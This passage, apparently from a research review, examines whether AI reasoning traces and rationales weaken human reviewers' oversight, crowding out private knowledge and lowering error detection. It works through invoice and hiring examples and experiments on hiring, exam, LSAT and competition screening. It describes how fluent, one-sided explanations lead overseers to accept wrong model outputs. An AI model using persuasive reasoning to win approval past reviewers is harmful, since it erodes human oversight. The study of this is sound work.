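The order of events matters for the second of these. A reviewer who takes the phone call before opening the invoice already has a reason not to pay in full, and the habit of defending a first preference would then make the reviewer less likely to discount the private fact. If the call comes after the reviewer has read and accepted the trace, the same habit would have the opposite effect.

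### How much a private fact should count

To say that a reviewer used a fact too little, one needs a standard for how much it should count. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that the payment is proper, and that it deserves this confidence, so four out of five such payments really are proper. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of paying. Suppose too that, among payments whose documents look like these, a call from the warehouse about damage is eight times as likely when the payment is improper as when it is proper. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the reviewer multiplies the odds by one eighth:

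4/1 × 1/8 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 mean a probability of one third. A reviewer who approves any payment that is more likely proper than not should hold this one.

Many people would instead settle on something between the model's view and their own. Someone who started from even odds and considered only the phone call would reach odds of 1 to 8, which is 11%. If this person gives 70% of the weight to the model and 30% to their own estimate, the result is

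0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 11% = 59%

and the payment goes through. The reviewer remembered the call, believed it and included it in the decision, yet still paid for nine broken chairs.

Giving the model less weight would fix this case, but the same weight would be wrong for an invoice the reviewer has no private information about. With about 32% of the weight on the model, the average here is the correct 33%. If the reviewer knows nothing extra about the next invoice and can only guess 50%, the same weights give 60%, although the best available estimate is the model's 80%.

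### The averaging habit

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naïve advice weighting. They hypothesised that people average their own prediction with an algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks. People who do this follow the algorithm too closely when their private information is valuable, and not closely enough when it isn't.

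In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They showed the expected bias, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers tested feature transparency, which means telling people what information the algorithm uses. Participants became better at judging when to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25%. They improved without any explanation of how the algorithm reached its predictions.

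The third experiment tried to stop the averaging by getting people to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. This cut prediction error by 34%. To see why it might help, suppose an algorithm predicts weekly sales of 100 umbrellas, but has no record of a festival that the shopkeeper knows will add about 50. The shopkeeper's own forecast is 140. Averaging the two forecasts with 70% of the weight on the algorithm gives 112, while adding the festival sales to the algorithm's figure gives 150. In a week with no festival, when the shopkeeper forecasts 80, the same averaging gives 94, while someone with no private information to add would keep the algorithm's 100.

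*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports the same approach with theory. It proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used. It proves in simplified models that this leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because human judgments contain random error.

People can underuse private information even when they see no reasoning, so if a reviewer ignores the phone call, the trace isn't necessarily the cause. A trace can also provide some feature transparency, since it often shows which documents the agent consulted. A short list of those documents might help as much without the persuasive argument.

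### How a trace could change the result

In this calculation, a trace could lead the reviewer to approve the payment in several ways. One is by increasing the weight the reviewer gives the model. A reviewer who averages will approve if they give the model more than about 56% of the weight. If they would give it 50% after seeing only the answer, but 70% after reading a confident trace, they would approve only with the trace.

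A reviewer who never averages could still go wrong by overestimating the model. If the trace makes an 80% chance look like 95%, the odds become 19 to 1, and dividing them by eight for the private fact still leaves a 70% chance. Above 89%, even a reviewer who weighs the private fact correctly will approve. If the model really is right 95% of the time in such cases, approving is also correct. A stronger model can therefore justify overriding some private facts, but only if its accuracy figure already accounts for facts missing from its files.

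Double counting is a subtler danger. Suppose the reviewer reads the same documents as the model, independently arrives at 80%, and then counts the model's 80% as new evidence. The odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 2 to 1 after the phone call, which is 67%, even though the model added nothing new. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and it is central to *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's analysis, the effect of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows.

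| How the reviewer combines the evidence | Chance that the payment is proper | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 33% | Hold |
| Average, half the weight on the model | 46% | Hold |
| Average, 70% on the model | 59% | Approve |
| Bayes' rule, but counting the documents twice | 67% | Approve |
| Bayes' rule, but taking the model's 80% for 95% | 70% | Approve |
| Bayes' rule, but discounting the model's evidence by 41% | 22% | Hold |

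The last row takes the discount that Conlon et al. measured and applies it to the logarithm of the model's odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. This reviewer makes the right decision here but would lose much of the model's help in other cases.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made both kinds of mistake at once. They gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they failed to allow for the overlap between the two. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concludes that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This is a reason not to assume that every reviewer starts out trusting the AI too much. If radiologists rely too heavily on their own reading, a display that moves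 them towards the AI could improve their decisions while reducing their use of what only they know.

### Measuring crowding out

Experimenters can rarely watch a reviewer weigh a fact, so they infer its use from results. Chen and colleagues compared how accurate people's decisions were with and without a private fact, both when the model's reasoning was hidden and when it was visible. This gives four accuracy figures. Subtracting the accuracy without the fact from the accuracy with it gives the gain from the fact. The estimate of crowding out is then

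(gain with reasoning hidden) − (gain with reasoning shown)

If the fact adds 20 percentage points for people who see only the answer and 14 for people who also see the reasoning, the estimate is the difference, six points. In the actual experiment, the gain shrank by two to three points.

The measure has an advantage over counting how often people agree with the model, because agreeing is often correct. It also allows for differences in general skill between the two sets of people, as long as those differences affect accuracy equally with and without the fact. But very different behaviour can produce the same estimate, as these invented figures show.

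| | Accuracy without the fact | Accuracy with the fact | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning hidden | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Reasoning shown, and it harms people who have the fact | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
| Reasoning shown, and it helps people who lack the fact | 66% | 80% | 14 points |

In the second row, people who know the private fact make worse decisions after reading the trace, which is what the term "crowding out" suggests. In the third, they do exactly as well as before, and the gain from knowing the fact shrinks only because the trace helps people who don't know it. Both rows produce an estimate of six points, but a company would want to hide the trace in the second case and show it in the third.

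The reason is that the estimate also equals the improvement that reasoning brings to people without the fact, minus the improvement it brings to people with it. It will be positive whenever reasoning helps people without the fact more, and they often have more room to improve. This is a realistic possibility, since Chen and colleagues report that reasoning brought "modest accuracy gains" when people had only the information the model had. A test therefore has to directly compare the accuracy of people who do have the fact, with and without the reasoning.

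Even that comparison measures how good the decisions are, not how much people use the private fact. People who had been giving the fact too much weight could use it less and become more accurate. A more direct test would give all reviewers the same case, but give some a private fact that favours approval and others one that favours rejection. If changing the fact changes fewer decisions when reviewers can see the model's reasoning than when they can't, the reasoning has reduced the fact's influence, whether or not the decisions got worse.

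## An experiment in which reviewers knew something the model did not

Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, published in November 2025, is the most direct test of crowding out. Their 752 participants each made 40 hiring decisions with a model's advice, and for the last 20 they also had a personality rating that the model lacked. People who saw the model's reasoning gained less from this rating than people who saw only its recommendation. But the rating still helped everyone, and the reasoning reduced its benefit by only two or three percentage points of accuracy.

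### A candidate with a missing rating

The education scale runs from 1, a bachelor's degree from an ordinary college, to 5, a doctorate from a prestigious one. On the experience scale, 1 means none and 5 means more than ten years. Chen and colleagues set the right answers with a formula that gives the most weight to the rating the model never saw:

score = 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

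The candidate in the trace described earlier had 1 for education and 3 for experience, which together contribute 4.6. If personality fit is also rated out of five, it adds between 1.5 and 7.5, for a total between 6.1 and 12.1. A candidate with 4 for both education and experience but 1 for personality scores 10.3. Without the personality rating, the model can compare only 8.8 with 4.6, and its inputs cannot show whether the candidate with the weaker record is the better hire.

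The model had to work out the employer's standards from a list of past decisions, which also left out personality. In the example Chen and colleagues print, two past applicants have identical ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, yet the employer hired one and rejected the other. The employer also hired someone with 4 for education and 2 for experience, but rejected two people with the same education rating and more experience. Differences in personality presumably explain these decisions. The trace nevertheless cites one of those rejections as evidence that the present candidate can't be good enough.

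### Three versions of the same advice

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 250 people to see only the recommendation, 250 to see brief reasoning with it, and 252 to see extensive reasoning. In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the model's advice, and then made a final decision. They did 20 rounds without the personality rating and then 20 with it. They earned $4 for taking part and up to $3 more in each half for good decisions. They got no feedback during the rounds.

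People who saw no reasoning had to watch an "AI is thinking" animation for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. Otherwise they could have answered sooner, and the effect of a shorter wait might have been mistaken for an effect of the reasoning.

Both texts differed from a raw trace. The brief version was a single paragraph cut from Gemini's original reasoning and lightly edited. The extensive version was the three-reason rewrite from the previous section, worded as if someone were still thinking the decision through. The rewriting removed any doubts or abandoned ideas, and those might have reminded a reader to look for something the model had missed. This makes the extensive version closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a real trace. A real trace could be less persuasive, so the experiment may overstate the harm from showing one.

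### What the reasoning changed

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, without the rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, with the rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups disagreed with the model much more often once they had the rating, and their decisions improved a great deal. In the 20 rounds with the rating, people who saw no reasoning departed from the model's recommendation about 4.5 times, compared with about 3.7 times for those who saw extensive reasoning. The rating led to about 3.6 more correct decisions in 20 for people who saw no reasoning, 3.2 for those who read brief reasoning, and 3.0 for those who read the extensive version. The two groups who saw reasoning therefore got between 82% and 89% of the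 benefit that people without it did.

A loss this small could partly be chance. If all decisions were independent, the gains of groups this size would typically differ by about 1.2 points by chance alone. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because some people are more easily persuaded than others. The evidence is therefore stronger for the 3.2-point loss with extensive reasoning than for the 2.0-point loss with the brief version.

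The length of the reasoning made little difference. Agreement was almost the same with one paragraph as with three reasons, and the gain from the rating differed by 1.2 points. A single plausible argument seems to have been enough to produce nearly all of the crowding out. If repeating the shared facts were the main cause, the longer text should have done clearly more damage.

### Did decisions get worse?

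The gain from the rating could have shrunk because people with the rating decided worse, or only because the reasoning improved decisions in the first 20 rounds, before they had the rating, where Chen and colleagues report modest accuracy gains. Those early gains are too small to explain the whole loss. The only options were to hire or not, so each time the reasoning persuaded someone to accept a recommendation they would have rejected, it corrected at most one wrong decision. Extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points in the rounds without the rating, so it can have raised accuracy there by at most 2.0 points. The gain from the rating shrank by 3.2 points, so at least 1.2 points of that must come from worse decisions in the rounds with the rating.

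| | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the gain from the rating | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Largest possible improvement without the rating | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Smallest possible fall in accuracy with the rating | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

If the reasoning did no harm in the rounds without the rating, the falls are at most 2.0 and 3.2 points. This calculation assumes that the reasoning only moved people towards the model. If it also led people to reject some bad recommendations, accuracy without the rating could have risen by more than agreement did, and the fall with the rating could be smaller or even zero. With the brief version in particular, a fall of 0.7 points could easily be luck.

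Still, people who had the rating most likely made slightly worse decisions after reading the reasoning. In the rounds with the rating, extensive reasoning raised agreement with the model's recommendations by 4.4 points. If accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points, then between 64% and 86% of those extra agreements were with wrong recommendations, and the rest were with correct ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning works as a persuasive shortcut and makes people trust the model too much. The results fit this explanation better than the alternative that people learned something useful from the text. The reasoning drew only on ratings and past decisions that left out personality, so it gave participants no good reason to discount the personality rating. It might have reminded them of a pattern they had forgotten, which would help when they had only education and experience to go on.

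### Does deciding first rule out anchoring?

Chen and colleagues argue that anchoring can't explain their results, because participants committed to a decision before they saw the model's. The model's recommendation therefore couldn't have anchored the initial decision in the same round. But participants made the decision that counted after seeing the recommendation and any reasoning, so the model's answer could still have anchored that one.

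Random assignment provides a better argument. All three groups saw a recommendation after deciding, so the recommendation alone can't explain why the groups differed. The reasoning must have added something, although it may have done so by strengthening the same anchor, since a recommendation not to hire is easier to dismiss when it comes without reasons.

The initial decisions weren't fully independent either. By the time the personality rating appeared, people in the reasoning groups had read 20 arguments about education and experience. They may have picked up the model's way of judging candidates and applied it before seeing the next recommendation. Comparing the groups' initial decisions in the last 20 rounds would test this. If people who had read reasoning already made less use of the rating in those decisions, the effect would have carried over from earlier rounds. If the groups differed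 only in their final decisions, the reasoning must have led people to abandon judgments they had already made.

Deciding first might also have made the effect smaller. People tend to defend choices they have made, and many reviewers here would have made theirs with the personality rating in front of them. Reviewers who read the model's reasoning before forming any opinion have no earlier choice to defend, so the reasoning might suppress more of what they know. Since everyone in this experiment decided first, we can't tell from it how much deciding first helps.

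### How far the result applies to reviewers at work

All participants did the two halves in the same order. They were more practised, and perhaps more tired, when the personality rating was added, so we can't credit the whole 18.2-point gain to the rating. Practice and tiredness should affect the three groups about equally, so comparing the groups is more reliable than looking at any single gain. But reading the model's reasoning for 20 rounds may build a habit of agreeing that seeing only its recommendations doesn't. If half the participants had started with the rating, Chen and colleagues could have separated this habit from the effect of the reasoning in each round.

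The lack of feedback matters for the same reason. A reviewer who pays for broken chairs will eventually hear about it from the warehouse manager, and may read the next trace more sceptically. Participants in the experiment couldn't find out that the model did badly whenever personality was decisive. But many workplaces also give little feedback, especially on rejected candidates.

Participants were members of the public. About 61% reported some hiring experience, but it was of limited use with invented candidates and a hidden formula. They could rely only on the training at the start of each half, whereas a real hiring manager might know from years of interviews how much personality matters in a particular team, and hold to that view with more confidence.

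The biggest difference from the invoice example is that participants could see the personality rating on the screen. They only had to weigh it, while the finance reviewer also has to remember the phone call. If a fluent trace also makes people less likely to recall a relevant fact, this experiment would not have measured that effect. The loss of two or three points is therefore a poor guide to the loss when the private information exists only in someone's memory.

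The model's age is less of a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the best models of late 2026, but a better model would still lack the personality rating. It might write a more convincing argument from the same two numbers, or it might detect that those numbers don't fully explain past decisions and flag that something is missing. These would probably have opposite effects on the reviewer.

### People who had a photograph of the house

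Earlier experiments also gave people information that an AI lacked, but none compared people who saw a reasoning trace with people who didn't. They tested older systems that returned a number or a label. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how people used private information before models gave reasons for their answers.

In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of 15 Californian houses. The AI was a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were each house's address, size and number of rooms. Some participants got only these facts, while others also got a photograph, and the researchers stressed to everyone that the AI had never been given any photographs. As in the hiring task, participants gave their own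 estimate before seeing the AI's.

| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person after seeing the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

People with the photograph did significantly better than the AI, and people without it did not, so private information clearly made a person worth including. The photograph reduced people's error by about $51,000 when they worked alone but by only $12,000 once they had the AI's estimate. Most of this drop occurred because the AI's estimate had already removed much of the error that a photograph could have corrected, so the drop overstates any crowding out.

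*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same experiment, allows for this by comparing how much people improved on the AI with how much they could have. Suppose the AI's estimate for a house is off by $150,000 and a participant's own estimate is off by only $50,000. Using their own estimate would remove $100,000 of error. If the participant compromises and ends up $90,000 off, they have removed $60,000 of error, or 60% of what was possible.

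Averaged over all the houses, the available improvement was $42,995 without the photograph and $61,970 with it. People captured 34% of it without the photograph and 45% with it. The photograph therefore increased both what people could add and the share of it they did add. But they still missed more than half of the available improvement, even though they saw no reasoning that could have distracted them. With or without the photograph, they also lost about $12,000 per house by departing from the AI when they shouldn't have.

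The 2022 paper also suggests that explanations could help by showing which facts an AI used, as feature transparency does. In the hiring experiment, an attentive participant could have noticed that the reasoning never mentioned personality. On average, though, participants who saw the reasoning agreed with the model more.

### Radiologists with clinical histories

Professional reviewers have more at stake and more knowledge to draw on. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that the AI had only the X-ray. The AI gave a probability for each condition without explaining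 why. The researchers first released the study in 2023, and the AI dates from 2019.

A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A cloudy patch on a lung is probably pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has had no cough, cancer becomes more likely. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each radiologist's stated probability with the combined verdict of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

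Access to the history reduced the average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions did not reduce it on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out.

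The history helped about as much with the AI as without it, and any difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues made the same comparison, but with the AI's reasoning instead of its predictions. This experiment shows no crowding out on average, though it can't rule out a modest amount. The history's whole benefit was less than one point on a 100-point probability scale. If the predictions had removed a fifth of that benefit, about the share people lost to extensive reasoning in the hiring task, the experiment could hardly have detected it.

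An average can also hide losses in the cases where what only the reviewer knows matters most. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines these cases. Its radiologists also read chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it had the most to add. When radiologists saw both, their judgments in those cases moved away from the fully informed answer.

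Some decline in the history's value is reasonable, because a good prediction from the X-ray leaves less to learn from the history. The working paper estimates how much less a perfectly rational radiologist would gain from the history after seeing the AI's prediction, and finds that the actual loss was about 2.6 times as large. Only the most skilled radiologists avoided this loss. The radiologists kept working just as actively but engaged less with the history, which fits the attention account of why groups overlook facts after hearing each other's preferences.

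The set-up is so similar to that of Agarwal and colleagues that the two papers may share data, so they shouldn't count as independent results. If the INSEAD analysis is right, a prediction can crowd out reviewers' private information even when no reasoning is shown. The hiring experiment can't measure this effect because all its participants saw the recommendation. The two or three points it found are the harm that reasoning added to any caused by the recommendation itself.

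### When several reviewers share one model

A company with many reviewers can also lose the variety in their judgments. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike. As people's choices converged, there was a decline in "unique human knowledge", the paper's term for knowledge that people have and an AI lacks. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

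Suppose five reviewers each get 70% of cases right and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time. Now suppose they all use the same model, which raises each reviewer's accuracy to 80% but leads them all to make the same mistakes. The vote is then right only 80% of the time, so the company makes worse decisions even though each reviewer has improved.

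This convergence matters only where several people review the same case, as on a hiring panel. A finance reviewer who works alone and moves from 70% to 80% is better at the job. Fügener and colleagues suggest giving different people different advice, which worked well for both individuals and the group in their tests. Showing reasoning could increase the convergence if the same argument persuades all the reviewers, but the hiring experiment didn't test groups.

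## Whether reviewers catch fewer errors when they read the reasoning

A reasoning trace could help reviewers catch a mistake such as the swapped digits on the supplier's invoice by pointing them to the faulty line, or it could make the work look finished so that nobody checks. The three main experiments on this question got different results. In one, people who read full traces solved fewer problems than people who saw only the model's answer. In another, traces led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. In the third, evaluators who saw written justifications overruled a model's mistaken rejections half as often.

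### Accepting more and judging better

Suppose the accounts agent makes 1,000 payment proposals, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the proposals approves 80% of the correct ones (the hit rate) and 40% of the wrong ones (the false acceptance rate, also called the overreliance rate). This reviewer stops 30 wrong payments and holds up 190 correct ones.

The company then adds the trace to the screen, and the reviewer starts approving 90% of the correct proposals and 57% of the wrong ones. This means the reviewer now holds up only 95 good payments, but also stops only 21 or 22 bad ones. The share of correct decisions rises from 79% to 88% because good payments far outnumber bad ones. If the company tracked only accuracy, it would conclude that the trace had made the reviewer better at spotting mistakes, when the reviewer had only become more willing to approve.

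Psychologists separate willingness from ability with signal detection theory. It assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is. Correct proposals usually look sounder than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the reviewer approves anything above a certain threshold. If each set follows a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

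d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell right proposals from wrong ones. When half the proposals are wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 can judge at most 69% of all proposals correctly, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 can judge at most 84% correctly.

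In the invoice example, d′ is about 1.1 both before and after the company adds the trace. If the trace had raised approval of correct proposals to 90% and left approval of wrong ones at 40%, d′ would have risen to 1.5, and the reviewer would have become better at telling correct proposals from wrong ones.

A second measure, the criterion, locates the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

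A negative c means the reviewer leans towards approving. In the example, c drops from −0.29 to −0.73, so only the threshold changes. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies the same two measures to AI models that act as judges.

Real displays can have this effect on people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI tools that recommend an answer with tools organised around hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendations made them more inclined to accept, and their sensitivity (d′) was no higher.

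### Exam problems that people could not solve

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. The participants knew the vocabulary, but most had little chance of solving the problems. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 were right, and four of them were. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had a reason to read carefully.

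About 25 people saw each display. Besides the four displays already described, Palod and colleagues tested a two-sided explanation, in which a second model argued for and against the answer. They compare it to peer review, where an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
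| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages. For the answer alone, z(0.604) − z(0.542) = 0.264 − 0.106, or about 0.16. For the full trace, z(0.750) − z(0.540) = 0.674 − 0.100, or about 0.57.

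People who saw only the answer were close to guessing. People who read the trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. They became more lenient, as the lower c shows, but leniency alone would have made them accept more wrong answers too. If their d′ had stayed at 0.16 while they accepted 75% of the right answers, they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones instead of 54%.

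By d′, a measure of how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, all four kinds of text beat the answer alone, and the full trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation. Those two tied on overall accuracy, at 60.4%. These results conflict with the abstract, where Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The summary and the trace also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though the trace reduced wrong acceptances by only 0.2 points. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation did both. On their own measure of false trust, the answer alone did worst, at 47.3%, against 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation.

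"Persuasive" better describes the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of right answers almost as much as the trace did but also raised acceptance of wrong ones by about four points. Participants also liked it best. They rated it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though another model wrote it after the AI had answered.

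None of these rankings is secure, because each display produced only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. d′ was 0.42 higher with the trace than with the answer alone, with a standard error of about 0.26. If traces had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in nine. This calculation treats each person's eight judgments as independent, so the real uncertainty may be greater. The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe that traces made people worse at catching errors, and only weak evidence that traces made them better.

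A trace may help people who can't solve the problem because they treat a bad trace as a warning. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% of the time when they didn't. Going by Palod and colleagues' accuracy figures, about 56% of the answers behind unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those behind helpful ones. An unhelpful trace was therefore a slight sign of a wrong answer, and participants reacted to it far more strongly than that difference justified. If a model wrote smoothly whether it was right or wrong, reviewers would lose even this clue.

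The choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. People who read two-sided explanations accepted 47 out of 100 wrong answers and rejected 32 out of 100 right ones. People who read traces accepted 54 out of 100 wrong answers and rejected 25 out of 100 right ones. If a wrong payment costs much more than a delayed one, the two-sided explanation looks better despite its slightly lower d′. But chance could easily produce a difference of seven points between groups this small.

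### Logic problems that people could partly solve

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample and found the opposite for full traces. Their 559 participants solved ten logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with a chat assistant beside each problem. One problem asks which of five statements most closely parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to consult the assistant at least once per problem and could ask it as many questions as they liked before choosing their own answer.

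The models solved five of the ten problems, so anyone who copied every answer would score 5. Any points above 5 come from the person.

| | Answer alone | Reasoning summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Margin over the model | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

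People who saw the full trace still beat the model, but by less than half the margin of people who saw only the answer. The drop of 0.72 is far too large to be due to chance in a sample this size. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that reasoning in either form would raise scores.

If people kept all five of the model's right answers, then by a rough calculation those who saw only the answer corrected 24% of its mistakes, those who read a summary corrected 22%, and those who read a full trace corrected 9%. The true rates are higher if people also spoiled some right answers, which they probably did. We can't tell from the total score whether the trace led people to miss more of the model's mistakes or to abandon more of its right answers, so we can't calculate d′ from it. But scores varied less from person to person with the full trace, as they would if more people were copying the model,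 which scored 5.

The full trace differed from the other two displays in both its length and the model that produced it. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries, but OpenAI doesn't release its raw reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from the same company, for the full traces. They picked problems on which the two models did equally well, so participants got equally good final answers. But the reasoning may not have been equally clear, and participants who asked gpt-oss-20b a follow-up question, such as why option 3 was wrong, may have got worse help.

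The other difference is that people in the full-trace group had to press a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues added the button to get participants to think for themselves first, which ought to have helped. But anyone who never pressed it had to work out the model's choice from a long and possibly confusing text. Participants hardly mentioned the button in their comments, so it probably wasn't the main cause of the lower scores. Even so, the experiment can't separate the effect of reading a full trace from the effects of a smaller model and a hidden answer.

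The comparison between the summary and the answer alone has neither problem, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw the answer without pressing anything. Their scores differed by only 0.07. The sample is large enough to make a loss of more than about 0.4 problems unlikely, so a summary probably does little harm on tasks like this one. It doesn't help either, although participants thought it did. They rated their trust in the assistant at 3.83 out of 5 with a summary and 3.61 without one.

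In the full-trace group, 35.3% of participants said they mostly took the assistant's answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31.1% said they used the trace as a guide through the problem, and 20.8% said they worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's. About a tenth found the trace a burden, and some of them asked for a shorter version. In the group that saw summaries, 27.5% said they mostly took the answers and 28.6% said they compared them with their own. These differences are consistent with the scores, but they could be due to chance.

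The full-trace group did worst but thought it had done as well as the others. In every group, confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. People were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Companies sometimes ask reviewers to pass a case to a colleague when they feel unsure, but on these figures, that rule would miss most of the cases that need a second look.

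### Screening entries to a competition

Both of those experiments used problems with a known answer and participants recruited online. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied people doing a real job. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures tackling social problems. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to pass or reject 48 entries for the next round. They made some decisions unaided, some with a recommendation from GPT-4, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale. GPT-4 is not a reasoning model, and its rationales are closer to post-hoc explanations than to reasoning traces.

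Lane and colleagues have revised the paper several times, and their findings on decision quality have become less favourable to rationales. In the 2025 version, evaluators with either kind of AI help made better decisions than unaided evaluators, and adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improve decision quality but recommendations with rationales do not. Both versions measure decision quality against expert opinion, since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. The newer version uses a panel of four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone.

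| | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the model's recommendation | 54% | About 75% | About 75% |
| Decision quality in the newer version | Baseline | Better | No better |
| Overruled the model's mistaken rejections | Not applicable | About 80% | About 40% |

The first row comes from Okoone. The 54% is how often unaided evaluators' judgments matched a recommendation they never saw. The abstract of an August 2025 version, reprinted under the same title by Ethical Psychology (2025), reports a similar effect, with agreement rising by 19 percentage points. Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. The rationale barely altered overall agreement and mattered mainly when the model recommended rejection.

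The last row comes from *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an ESSEC Knowledge podcast interview with Charles Ayoubi, one of Lane's co-authors. It covers entries that the experts rated highly but GPT-4 recommended rejecting. Evaluators overruled the model in about 80% of these decisions when they saw only its recommendation, but in about 40% when they also saw its rationale. The false acceptance rate, as used above, therefore tripled from about 20% to about 60% for these mistaken rejections. This is by far the largest effect in the three experiments. But Ayoubi was giving round numbers in conversation, and the mistaken rejections may have involved only a few entries, since there were only 48 in all.

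Okoone reports that rationales also helped evaluators pass fewer entries that the experts thought weak. But the evaluators rejected more good entries, which is what happens when people become stricter without becoming better judges. This is a bad result for a competition, because a good idea rejected in the first round won't be considered again. It might be acceptable for payments, because the company can still pay a legitimate invoice next week.

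The invoice agent, by contrast, is arguing for approval. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that this matters, because evaluators followed GPT-4's recommendations to pass an entry about as often with a rationale as without one. The hiring trace quoted earlier was also an argument for rejection. Arguments for rejection may be more persuasive, perhaps because rejections are easier to defend. If so, a trace that ends in "Pay $2,800" might do less damage than these results suggest.

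### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation can be certain.

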